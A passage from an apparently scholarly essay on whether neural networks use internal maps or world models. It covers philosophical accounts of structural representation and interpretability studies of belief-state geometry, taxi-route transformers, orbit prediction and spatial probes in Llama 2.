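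Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that a system's success depends on how similar its internal state is to the target. A change to a rat's internal map changes where the rat goes, but whether the rat then finds food also depends on the maze. If the maze changes to suit the new map, the rat may do as well as before. The map's structure alone therefore has no stable relation to success, but its similarity to the maze does. One objection is that only the internal state is a cause, and not its similarity to the target, since an experimenter can change the similarity only by changing the internal state or the target. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that this confuses what a system does with whether it succeeds.

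This reply suggests another experiment, in which the researcher changes the target and leaves the network alone. If the activations are 0, 1, 2 and 6, moving room D three metres further away makes the distances match perfectly. The subtraction network's average error then falls from 1.5 metres to zero, while the look-up network's rises from zero to 1.5 metres because its stored commands are for the old corridor. The match improves for both networks, but only the one that uses it becomes more accurate. With an artificial network, this is often the easier experiment because the researcher doesn't have to rebuild everything that reads the activations.

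### Place cells and the bee dance

The rat's place cells are the most popular example of an exploited correspondence. Cells for nearby places tend to activate each other, so their pattern of co-activation matches the layout of the places, even though these cells do not lie next to each other in the brain. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine an experiment in which someone distorts this pattern after the rat has learned a maze. If the rat exploits the match, it should find food less often, and its performance should fall in proportion to the distortion.

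They offer this as a thought experiment. The evidence they and Artiga cite is mostly about timing. Before a rat runs along a track, the cells that represent places on the track fire in the order the rat will pass those places. This fits with the rat comparing routes by how long their sequences take and picking the shortest, but Artiga only supposes that the rat does this.

Even if rats do compare routes this way, the mechanism could take several forms. Camp's review, *Representation in Cognitive Function by Nicholas Shea*, describes three. One system lists pairs of neighbouring places, chains the pairs into routes, and attaches to each route a numeral for its length. Another replays stretches of routes the rat has taken before, joins them where they meet, and measures how long each combination takes. A third spreads activity outwards from the starting place until it reaches the goal, then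 prunes the branches that lead nowhere. All three could find the shortest route, but they would fail in different ways. For instance, the first two build routes piece by piece and can miss some, while the spreading system can't. Camp regards only the spreading system as strongly map-like and thinks the evidence that rats use it is still tentative.

Bees might use the clear structure of the honeybee's dance without using any relation between one dance and another. A bee that has found food performs a waggling run in the hive. The duration of the run corresponds to the distance to the food, and its orientation corresponds to the direction. Camp explains that these are two separate codes in one dance. A bee following the dance could turn the duration into a flight distance and the orientation into a heading.

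*Honey Bees Extract Map Coordinates from the Dance* describes an experiment in which researchers caught recruits as they left the hive, released them at distant sites, and tracked them by radar. A bee that only followed the dance's flying instruction would fly the danced distance and direction from its release site and search around the point where it ended up. Instead, the bees' searches were biased away from that point and towards the food's true location. The paper concludes that the dance conveys both a flying instruction and a location on a map.

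This resembles the lengthened-corridor experiment, because the message stays the same while its relation to the surroundings changes. It is good evidence that recruits combine the dance with what they know about the landscape. However, the researchers moved the bees without altering their internal states, so the result can't show which relations inside the bee correspond to the landscape.

### The thermostat objection

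If detectors also exploit structure, the requirement excludes very little. Morgan raised this objection in *Representations gone mental* (2013), and Artiga reports similar arguments from Nirshberg and Shapiro and from Marco Facchin. For example, the metal strip in a thermostat bends more as the room gets warmer, so its possible shapes have the same order as the possible temperatures. The thermostat could not control the heating without some such mapping, so it has a structural representation if using such a mapping is enough for one.

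In *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, Facchin applies the objection to the most demanding account he could find, which requires a structural similarity that the system can exploit, a representation that can operate apart from its target, and some way to detect errors. Facchin argues that some receptors, which are cells or devices that respond reliably to a condition, meet every requirement and still serve only as links in a causal chain. He compares them to a gun's firing pin, whose position indicates whether someone has pulled the trigger. Guns have firing pins for that reason, but nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger.

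Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the relations between the strip's shapes do not matter. The thermostat would still work if the shape for 33 °C were more like the shape for 17 °C than the one for 34 °C, provided each shape occurred at the right temperature and switched the heating correctly. They also distinguish detectors like the strip from internal maps by what controls behaviour. A walker who knows a route by habit turns left at the church because the church is there, whereas a walker using satellite navigation follows instructions that depend partly on the device's internal map.

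The argument from the scrambled shapes is more persuasive than the one from control. Body clocks, for example, show that a detector can run for a while without its target, so independence from the target does not distinguish maps from detectors. The scrambled thermostat, by contrast, fails the same test as the cricket's cell and the look-up network. Artiga thinks the two sides are partly arguing about different things, since the critics mean the use of vehicles and the defenders probably mean something stricter.

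Facchin has since withdrawn part of his argument. In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, he points out that a map of Europe is a single vehicle whose parts mirror the parts of Europe. A thermometer's reading at one moment has no such parts. Only the whole range of possible readings mirrors the range of temperatures, so thermometers are not maps in the demanding sense. Many of the matches found in earlier experiments on neural networks are of the thermometer's kind. When Abdou and colleagues compared BERT's activations with the colour space, the activation for "violet" came from one sentence and the activation for "olive" from another. The network did not have to hold both activations at once, so nothing in those runs required it to compare them.

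Noise makes the division less sharp. Mallory notes that an orderly code can limit the damage from noise, since a small change in the vehicle then makes only a small change in what it stands for. Suppose random disturbances sometimes shift an activation in the look-up network by 1. With the code 0, 1, 2, 3, the network mistakes a room for its neighbour. With 2, 0, 3, 1, it can mistake A for D, at the other end of the corridor. The order of the code now affects success even though nothing in the network compares two activations. The network exploits the match by the test of strengthening and weakening, but not by Mallory's standard, because no computation acts on the relations. A researcher should report both whether success depends on the match and which component, if any, responds to it.

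### Two causal conditions

Li and colleagues use a probe to define when a network uses a model. The model is causally complete if what the probe reads determines the network's whole output, and causal if it determines some varying aspect of that output. Both conditions exclude a model that a probe can find but the rest of the network doesn't use.

But neither condition tests whether the network uses relations. If the probe reads the present room and the goal, the model is causally complete in both the look-up network and the subtraction network, because those two facts determine every command. It remains complete when the subtraction network uses the code 0, 1, 2, 6, even though half of the commands are then wrong. Completeness requires only that the output depend on the model, so a model can be complete even if its match with the world doesn't make the output correct.

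In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its results to a shared running state, so several layers may read or write the same model. A change at one layer may have little effect because a later layer restores the information. A failed intervention is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one.

### From Poland to Warsaw

Williams divides the question of exploitation in two. Causal sensitivity concerns whether later processing responds to the internal relations. Two neurons may differ slightly in colour, for example, but nothing in the brain responds to that difference. Success relevance concerns whether the match with a particular target helps the system do its task. Distances in a frog's neural activity could by chance mirror distances between asteroids, but this would not explain how the frog catches flies. This leaves open what counts as success for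 a system that deals only in text.

Many interventions on language models do not even test whether the network is sensitive to relations between activations. If a researcher changes an activation and the output changes, the output depends on that activation, but it may not depend on the activation's distance or direction from any other. Williams makes this point about work by Meng and colleagues, who traced the effects of particular activations.

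Williams finds better evidence in a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They asked language models for, say, the capital of Poland, after an example giving Paris as the capital of France. At certain layers the model added a specific vector to its running state, which changed the answer that state would have produced from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector to the state in other prompts, a state that would have produced "China" tended towards "Beijing", and one that would have produced "Somalia" tended towards "Mogadishu".

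The intervention often failed to change the answer and only moved the right capital higher in the model's ranking of possible next words. In 37% of cases it had no effect. It failed less often for some other relations, such as that between a verb and its past tense.

This is closer to using a relation than a simple overwrite is, because one vector can work for many countries only if their capitals lie in roughly the same direction and at roughly the same distance from them. The 37% suggests that the pattern is incomplete, or that the models also find capitals in other ways. The study does not show that a model measures the offset from France to Paris and then applies it to Poland, which Williams offers as a speculative extension. The model could instead have learned the vector for capitals in training and used the example only to select it.

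A direct test would separate the effect of changing the relation from the effect of changing the states themselves. A researcher could shift the states for Poland and Warsaw by the same amount, which preserves the offset between them, and compare the result with shifting only one state, which changes the offset. As with the look-up network, the later layers would still have to process the shifted states as Poland and Warsaw. Otherwise, the researcher could not tell whether an effect came from the changed relation or from an unreadable activation.

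### What attention can compare

Mallory argues that attention heads, the parts of a transformer that compare the words of a text, make the relations between vectors available for use. For words with vectors xᵢ and xⱼ, a head computes a score

score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

where W_Q and W_K are matrices learned in training and the dot means that the head multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The score affects how much information passes from one word's position to the other's. A head is therefore a component whose output depends on a relation between two vehicles, as the sensitivity requirement demands.

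A head may respond to a different relation from the one a researcher has measured. Suppose both of its matrices keep only the second of two units. The vectors (3, 0) and (4, 0) are close together but have a score of 0, while (0, 4) and (9, 4) are far apart but have a score of 16. A similarity analysis of the whole layer would rank the two pairs in the opposite order. To show that a head uses a match with colours or cities, a researcher has to look for the match in the quantities the head computes. A head also compares only the words in the current text, so it can't use the relation between "violet" and "olive" when only one of them is present.

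Mallory's contrast with recurrent networks, which have no such operation, holds for comparisons between the vectors of separate words, but a network can use a relation without attention. The subtraction network needs just one output unit, with a connection of +1 from the goal and −1 from the present room. Any network that holds two quantities at once can compare them this way. Williams suggests that even in a transformer, the layers after attention may compute the offset between a country and its capital. Attention makes comparisons between words easy, but whether a network has it isn't evidence of whether the network uses a given match.

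### Steering a car along a curve

When the internal states that represent a target form a curve, an intervention can test their order as well as their individual effects. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a 2026 article from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a network trained on "mountain car", a standard simulation of a car in a valley. The network predicts the next image from the car's current state and a push to the left or right. Its activations for the car's different positions lie along a curve, with neighbouring positions next to each other.

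The researchers fitted a smooth curve to these points and moved the activation along it. In the predicted images, the car moved smoothly up and down the hill. They also tried the more common method of moving in a straight line from one activation to another. Along parts of the line, the output became garbled. Some lines crossed another part of the curve, and the car suddenly jumped to the position corresponding to that part.

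This is stronger evidence than a single overwrite, because the order of the activations carries over into the order of the images. Paßler and Doerig require this kind of influence, in which a structure shapes behaviour in a way that preserves the structure. But the experiment does not show that the network compares positions. A network that turned each point on the curve into the right image, one at a time, would produce the same smooth motion. Goodfire's researchers also changed the network's predictions without testing whether they improve when the curve matches the valley more closely.

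The garbled images also complicate the search for a causal model. Li and colleagues suggest testing whether the model still determines the output when the network is in an internal state that no normal input produces. The straight lines lead into such states. If the model fails there, its range is limited, but it may still account for everything the network does with ordinary images.

### A map that goes unused

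Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) draw the clearest distinction between having a match and using it, in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They gave language models a list of fruits as a "world". Each fruit had a place on a hidden grid, for example four by four, and the list recorded a random walk of 48 to 80 steps between neighbouring fruits. The models then saw pairs of fruits that illustrated a move of two steps to the right, and had to make the same move from a new fruit.

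Park and colleagues showed that language models form an internal map of such a grid from the walk alone. Lepori and colleagues then found that models fail at tasks like the two-step move even when they have formed the map. Matsutani and colleagues added up to 32 worked demonstrations before the question. Each included an answer but had its own walk and pairs, with the fruits in different places, so the model could not copy the answer. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families. Demonstrations helped even when their grid had a different shape from the one in the question.

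To test whether the map itself had improved, they trained a probe to give each fruit a few coordinates and to predict from the distance between two fruits whether the two were neighbours. The probe did about equally well with and without demonstrations. A probe-free measure, based on how close together the activations of neighbouring fruits are, also stayed roughly constant. But the map had moved, so a probe trained with demonstrations failed to recover the map in a prompt without them. Anyone who used a single fixed probe might have concluded that one of the two prompts produced no map.

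The researchers then removed the grid information from the activations for the walk. They replaced each fruit's coordinates in the map with the average over all fruits, retrained the probe, and repeated this many times, because later layers can restore what an earlier erasure removed. As a control, they made changes of the same size in random directions outside the map. Erasing the map reduced the probability of the correct answer more than the control did, and the difference was larger when the prompt contained demonstrations. The model therefore relied on the match more with demonstrations, even though the match was equally good without them.

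Two other measurements suggest how this happens. With demonstrations, the activations for the fruits in the two-step examples lined up more closely with the grid, and attention in the middle and later layers shifted from those examples to the walk. Both shifts would help the model apply the move to the map, but neither measurement shows that the changes cause the improvement.

Matsutani and colleagues say that greater use of the map explains only part of the gain, since demonstrations also teach shortcuts such as ruling out candidates. Their control shows that not every change of that size causes the same loss, but it doesn't compare the map with other information relevant to the task. They also found that demonstrations improved results in the board game Othello, on visual puzzles and on web tasks, but they ran the erasure only on the grids. Erasing the map removes each fruit's position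 along with all its relations to the others, so swapping the coordinates of two fruits would be a more specific test. If the model finds its answer by moving across the map, its answers should change to fit the new arrangement.

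## Testing whether the internal state changes as its target does

The fruit grids stay still while a language model works on them, but a taxi or a planet moves. A network could represent a moving target correctly at every moment, and use that representation, without having a rule for what the target does next. Researchers disagree about whether a model of the target has to include such a rule.

Li and colleagues require only that the network represent the present state, because they wanted a minimal set of criteria that experimenters can test. There is also an argument in principle for this requirement. If a cart has a good camera, the network steering it can compute the cart's position from each image alone. Its internal state then tracks the cart from room to room, even though nothing in the network carries one state over into the next. Someone who knows that state can still explain the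 cart's turns and redirect it, so it seems reasonable to say that the network models where the cart is.

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, use a stricter definition, which they call the prevailing one. Under it, a world model tracks objects, their states, and the rules by which those states change. The case for this standard is that people want models for tasks that require such rules. If someone covers the camera, a network without a rule loses its position at the first move, while a network with one can keep counting rooms. Planning also needs a rule, because no camera can show a room the cart has not reached.

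### Updating and translating in either order

The corridor's condition for matching dynamics covered a single command, "go to the next room". The stricter requirement covers them all. Suppose a command a takes the target from state s to a next state τ(s, a), the network has its own rule τ′ for its internal states, and h translates each state of the target into an internal state. The dynamics match when

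h(τ(s, a)) = τ′(h(s), a)

for every state and every command, so that it makes no difference whether one updates or translates first. Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024), in *An Internal Model Principle For Robots*, call such a translation a homomorphism. The words "every command" matter. The network that gives C and D the same activation passes for "forward" and fails for "back".

A robot can't check this equation because it has access to the world only through its sensors. Weinstein and colleagues therefore define a property it could check from the inside. They call a robot surpriseless if no two sequences of commands ever lead it to the same internal state but different sensor readings, so that the internal state always predicts the reading. They prove that if a robot can get from any situation to any other, it is surpriseless exactly when its internal states are bisimilar to the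 environment.

A bisimulation is a list of pairs, each made up of one state of the world and one internal state, that meets three conditions:

- The two starting states form a pair on the list.
- If a pair is on the list, then the pair that results from any command is on it too.
- The two members of a pair always go with the same sensor reading.

Suppose four rooms form a ring, with a lamp lit in rooms 1 and 3, and the only command is "next room". A robot with two internal states, "lit" and "dark", that alternate at every move will always predict the lamp correctly. The bisimulation pairs "lit" with rooms 1 and 3, and "dark" with rooms 2 and 4. The robot can't distinguish room 1 from room 3, but no sequence of moves would reveal a difference between them. A robot with eight internal states, which record both the room and whether the lap is odd or even, predicts equally well. Bisimulation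 therefore allows both merged and duplicate states, as long as the predicted readings are correct after every sequence of commands.

It becomes isomorphism when the robot merges every pair of command histories that it can merge without surprise, and no two places in the world stay indistinguishable forever. Weinstein and colleagues show that one landmark is usually enough to meet the second condition. If some sensor reading occurs in exactly one place, and no command leads from two different places to the same place, the smallest surpriseless robot is isomorphic to its environment. In the corridor, a charger light visible only in D would be enough. Rooms A, B and C all look dark, but the light appears after one step forward from C, two from B and three from A. The robot therefore needs four internal states, and the transitions between them must match those between the rooms.

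This is a better argument for strict matching than the good regulator theorem because it concerns internal states and how they change, while the older theorem concerns only responses. But it applies to an ideal case in which the world is deterministic and the surprise is zero. The construction also searches an infinite tree of command sequences, so it can't serve as a training method. Weinstein and colleagues mention, but don't resolve, an objection from philosophers who reject internal representations, which is that a structure can resemble the environment without representing it.

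### Small errors over many steps

A trained network will not satisfy any of these equations exactly. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows for error. A transducer is a system with hidden states that takes actions as inputs and produces outputs, possibly at random. A translation from one transducer to another is an ε-homomorphism if, for every state and action, the translated probabilities for the next state and output differ from the other system's by at most ε. The starting probabilities must also agree to within ε. The difference is measured in total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities the two systems give to any one event.

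Errors add when translations are chained, so an error of 0.01 followed by one of 0.02 gives at most 0.03. They also build up over time. If predictions n steps ahead count with weight γⁿ, where γ is below 1, the total difference in what the two systems predict is at most

ε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.1 for ε = 0.001 and 1 for ε = 0.01, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 9. Without such a discount there is no useful bound, and Cifuentes gives a pair of systems whose long-run predictions differ as much as possible however small ε is. For example, if an internal state has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, it is still right after a hundred steps in 37% of runs, and after five hundred in fewer than 1%. Anyone who claims that a network's dynamics approximately match its target's should therefore specify the number of steps.

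Cifuentes also asks whether two systems that behave alike must be alike inside. Ordinary transducers need not be, since some behaviours have implementations with no approximate homomorphism between them. But under some mild conditions, the smallest predictive transducers for similar behaviours are themselves similar. A transducer is predictive if its hidden states contain no information about the future that is missing from the record of past actions and outputs. The states of the smallest predictive transducers group past records by what those records imply about the future, and researchers have looked for such states in trained networks.

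### One Bayesian update

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) starts with an observer trying to predict a text generated by a hidden process. The observer knows exactly how the process works but sees only the text, and so must infer which state the process is in. The best the observer can do is assign each state a probability and revise these probabilities, together called a belief state, after every symbol.

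Take a door in the corridor that is either open or closed. At each step a sensor reports "open" or "closed" and is right 80% of the time. The door then changes with a probability of 10%. For the report "open", the joint probabilities of getting that report and ending in each state are

| | Door ends open | Door ends closed |
|---|---|---|
| Door was open | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| Door was closed | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |

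If T is this table of numbers and η is the belief written as a row, the new belief is

η′ = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT)

With a starting belief of (0.5, 0.5), the first entry of ηT is 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.37, and the second is 0.13. Their sum, 0.5, is the probability of getting the report. Dividing both entries by this sum gives (0.74, 0.26), so the observer gives the door a 74% chance of being open. A second "open" raises this to 84%, and a "closed" after that lowers it to 55%. The same reports in the order "closed, open, open" give 77%, because recent reports count for more.

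The belief changes at every report, even if the door stays open throughout, and it can take infinitely many values, while the door has only two states. A network that mirrors the belief would therefore look quite different inside from one that mirrors the door.

### A fractal in the activations

In their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a hidden process called Mess3, which has three states and emits the symbols A, B and C. Each state emits one symbol more often than the others. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) describes a version in which that symbol has a probability of 85% and the process moves to each of the other two states with a probability of 5%. A belief about the three states is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the probability of that state is the point's distance from the side opposite its corner.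 When Shai and colleagues plotted the beliefs an ideal observer would reach after every possible sequence, the points formed a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next symbol, recorded its 64-dimensional final activations for all input sequences, and fitted a linear map from activations to beliefs. The mapped points closely reproduced the fractal. The map's mean squared error fell during training, and it stayed about the same when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. As a control, they kept the fractal but shuffled which sequence belonged to which point. The fitted map then sent every activation to the middle of the triangle, so the pattern did not come from the regression.

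Mess3 itself has only three states. The fractal describes the beliefs about those states that an ideal observer would hold after seeing only the symbols. If the network had kept one point for each state, it would have mirrored the process more closely but predicted less accurately, because it would have had to represent a single state even when the evidence was mixed.

In Mess3, different beliefs always imply different probabilities for the next symbol, which the network has to output. This weakens the result, because the task nearly forces the network to represent the belief, and the model is therefore hardly emergent as Li and colleagues define it. Shai and colleagues addressed this with a second process, RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then a third bit that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same probabilities for the next bit.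 Distances between the network's representations of these beliefs followed the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) far better than the distances between next-bit probabilities (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that it would need only for later predictions. However, the linear map worked only on the activations of all layers together, which gave it several times as many parameters to fit.

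### How the network arrives at the belief

A transformer has no built-in way to apply the update rule, because it reads all the earlier symbols at once, whereas the rule takes one belief and one new symbol at a time. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 starts from the belief an observer would hold before seeing any symbols, and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol. The correction shrinks by a fixed factor for each step back from the current position.

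The following table shows the same shortcut applied to the door. The latest report adds 0.24 if it is "open" and subtracts 0.24 if it is "closed". Earlier reports count the same way, but the amount is multiplied by 0.8 for each step back.

| Reports, oldest first | Chance that the door is open (exact rule) | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| open | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| open, open | 0.84 | 0.93 |
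| open, open, closed | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| open, open, open | 0.86 | 1.09 |

The last sum isn't even a possible probability. In the transformers, the activations after attention likewise formed a fractal of the wrong shape, and the next part of the network turned it into the right one. The network arrives at nearly the correct belief after each symbol without computing it from the previous belief. Its states change as the ideal observer's do, but it computes them differently. This counts as matching dynamics if τ′ only has to describe how the network's states follow one another, but not if τ′ has to be a rule that the network itself applies. The first, weaker reading is enough to predict the network's next state from its present one. The stronger reading matters to anyone who wants to edit the state and have the change carry forward, since a transformer may work the belief out again from the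 text.

It is hard to tell which process a network mirrors, because several hidden processes can generate the same text. Some of them need fewer dimensions if their states don't have to be ordinary probabilities. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025), another follow-up paper, reports that networks of several designs learn the geometry with the fewest dimensions, which may differ from the geometry of the process that generated the text.

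The internal belief can also be simpler than the ideal one. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small processes side by side and combined their outputs into a single symbol at each step. A full belief about all five together has 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. About ten dimensions came to account for 95% of the variance in the network's activations, where the full belief would have needed 135. If the processes are suitably independent, the separate beliefs lose nothing. When the processes depended on one another, the networks still began with separate beliefs, at some loss of accuracy, and added dimensions only later in training.

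The evidence from ordinary language is thinner. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies 13 groups of features with triangle-like or similar shapes in the language model Gemma-2-9B, and treats them as preliminary. A group of features can cover a triangle even if the position inside it predicts nothing that single features don't. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hides a variable in readable text. The variable has eight states arranged in a ring and moves only between neighbours. The activations of a model trained on this text reproduced the order of the ring. Those of a control model did not, yet it identified the current state fairly well, so a network can track the state in this text without having learned how it moves. This is possible because every word carries some evidence about the current state, and enough words together are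 sufficient. Knowing the previous state helped only just after a switch.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A stricter test uses cases where the transitions make a difference. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southeast". The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way stretches of street. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random routes. The networks did the task well, and the first found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origins and destinations.

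Nearly every turn that the networks proposed was legal, but a high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence that a network models its target. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are a thousand discs high, a program that keeps no record of the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

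Their own tests rest on a theorem from the 1950s by John Myhill and Anil Nerode. In the simplest machine that produces a set of legal sequences, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. The compression test takes two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination, and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after each, where allowing a turn means giving it a probability above 1%. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states, and compares the continuations the network allows after only one of them with those that are actually legal after only one. Precision is the share of the network's distinguishing continuations that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct ones that the network finds.

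| Training data | Legal next turns | Linear probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered distances | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random wanderings | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first two columns suggest that all three networks model the city. The remaining columns suggest that the first two networks don't, and that the third tells places apart very well but often treats two routes to the same place differently. The compression test is strict, though. Two routes to the same state should allow the same continuations, so a pair of routes scores zero if the network allows even one continuation after the first that it rejects after the second. A turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other is enough. The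 score therefore measures how often the network is inconsistent, not by how much.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the networks' routes. Their method kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. For the network trained on random walks, the map contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have had to pass over others. Random errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the network's own rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

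The researchers then found a practical effect by adding detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's turn with a random legal one and let the network continue.

| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Altered distances | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random wanderings | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

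Each entry is the share of routes that remained valid. The networks rank in the same order as on the compression scores, which supports the compression test. But the third network's large lead may also come from its training data, since a network trained on shortest routes has had no examples of a driver who has gone the wrong way. The collapse is good evidence that such a network can't apply any knowledge it has of the streets off the usual routes, but weaker evidence that it has no such knowledge.

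Later work on the network's internal state makes that caution more pressing. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan in the network trained on random wanderings, the same one whose routes implied the impossible streets. The paper concludes that learning a layout and navigating it reliably are separate achievements. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) finds that training a network to predict several turns at once raises its compression score, presumably because routes with the same possible continuations then require the same prediction. The poor scores of 2024 were therefore partly due to the training method.

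### Orbits and the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the target was a solar system. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). Under Newton's laws, the future of such a system depends only on its state, which consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities. The researchers wanted to know whether the network would use that state in a new task.

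The inductive bias probe trains the network a little further on a small set of examples whose answers depend only on the state. It then tests how the network extends those answers to new cases, and repeats the process with many such sets. If the network has organised its knowledge around the state, it should give the same answer for histories that lead to the same state, and usually different answers for histories that lead to different states.

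The simplest case in the study is a line of five positions with the moves "left", "right" and "stay". After ordinary training, every network's top prediction was always a legal move. The study then gave the positions random labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for telling different ones apart. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates one running state at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The networks tended to lump together positions that allow the same next moves, which here means the three between the ends. A network can name a legal next move from this grouping but can't update it correctly, because the middle position is two steps from either end and the others are only one step from an end.

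For the planets, the researchers trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. In one sample of solar systems, the result was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's, while a comparison model given the true state produced the right law every time. These formulas shouldn't be taken as laws the network has learned, because the search always returns some formula, and bad predictions will produce a strange one. The more important result is that the network couldn't learn to predict forces tolerably well, even though it predicted orbits perfectly.

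In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded the data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. A linear probe on the network's learned representations of these symbols recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead, added noise during training to keep errors from building up, and varied how much of the past the network could use.

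| Past positions visible | Fit of a linear probe for force | Fit for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given a long history of positions seems to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue the curve, whereas one given only the last two positions represents the force. The network with the longer history predicted better, so a researcher who tests only for forces could miss an accurate model that uses different quantities. The result for forces is also less striking than it looks. Over short steps, the force is nearly proportional to the next position minus twice the present one plus the previous one. A network that predicts the next position from the last two therefore has all three positions in its activations, and a linear probe can combine them into the force even if the network never does.

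### Behaviour or activations

Li and colleagues will not infer a model from behaviour, however accurate it is. A table that lists every legal continuation of every history would pass the compression and distinction tests perfectly, but nobody would say that it contains a map. Vafa and colleagues, by contrast, distrust probes. Many ways of assigning states to activations may fit equally well, and a probe can't show which of them the network relies on. A probe may also give different results when the researcher codes the same state differently, while the behavioural tests depend only on whether two histories lead to the same state.

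The lookup table matters less for larger targets. Tic-tac-toe has at most 362,880 orders of play, so a table is easy to store. In Manhattan, about two streets leave each intersection, so there are roughly 10³⁰ routes of a hundred turns from a single starting point. No network could store all of those, so one that treats equivalent routes alike across a large random sample must be merging histories somewhere inside. For a target of that size, passing the behavioural tests is real evidence about the internals, although it doesn't show where the merged state is or what form it takes. Failing them shows less, because the later layers may use a good map poorly.

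A linear probe found the intersection 99% of the time in the network trained on random walks, yet that network failed half of the compression test. Both results are possible because the probe reads only a few directions in activation space, while the later layers can use all of them. If traces of the route remain in the activations, they can change which turns the network allows, even when the probe finds the same intersection for two different routes. In the terms of Li and colleagues, the model is then present but not causally complete, because the output depends on more than the intersection and the destination.

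An intervention could show why a network continues two routes differently when they end at the same intersection and have the same destination. A researcher would copy activations from one run into the other, copying only the directions that the probe reads in one trial and only the remaining directions in another. If copying the remaining directions makes the continuation match the other route's, the network's map is sound and something else is interfering with it. If copying the probe's directions does this, the two routes lead to slightly different places on the map, and the probe was too coarse to detect the difference.

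## Deciding whether the target is the world or the text

The taxi networks learned about Manhattan only from lists of turns, and most language models learn about the world mainly from text. Writers who mention Warsaw are more likely to mention Kraków than Nairobi, so a table of how often place names appear together resembles a table of how close the places are. Activations that match one table will roughly match the other. A network's "map" therefore has two possible targets, the places and the statistics of their names. Williams warns that the match with the places may be only a side effect of the match with the statistics.

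Whether a network's internal state matches the world or the text more closely doesn't settle which of them it models. A sailor who draws a chart from other people's reports will copy their mistakes, so the chart may fit the reports better than the coast, yet it is still a chart of the coast. Conversely, a network that smooths out random errors in its text may match the geography better than the text does, even if it only predicts words.

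### A map inside Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They compiled six lists of names with known locations or dates and ran each name through the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. At every layer they recorded the activations for the name's last token (a word or piece of a word) and trained a linear probe to predict the latitude and longitude or the date from them. The table gives R² for names left out of the probe's training, at a layer 60% of the way through the model.

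| List | Names | Linear probe, 7B | Linear probe, 70B | Non-linear probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
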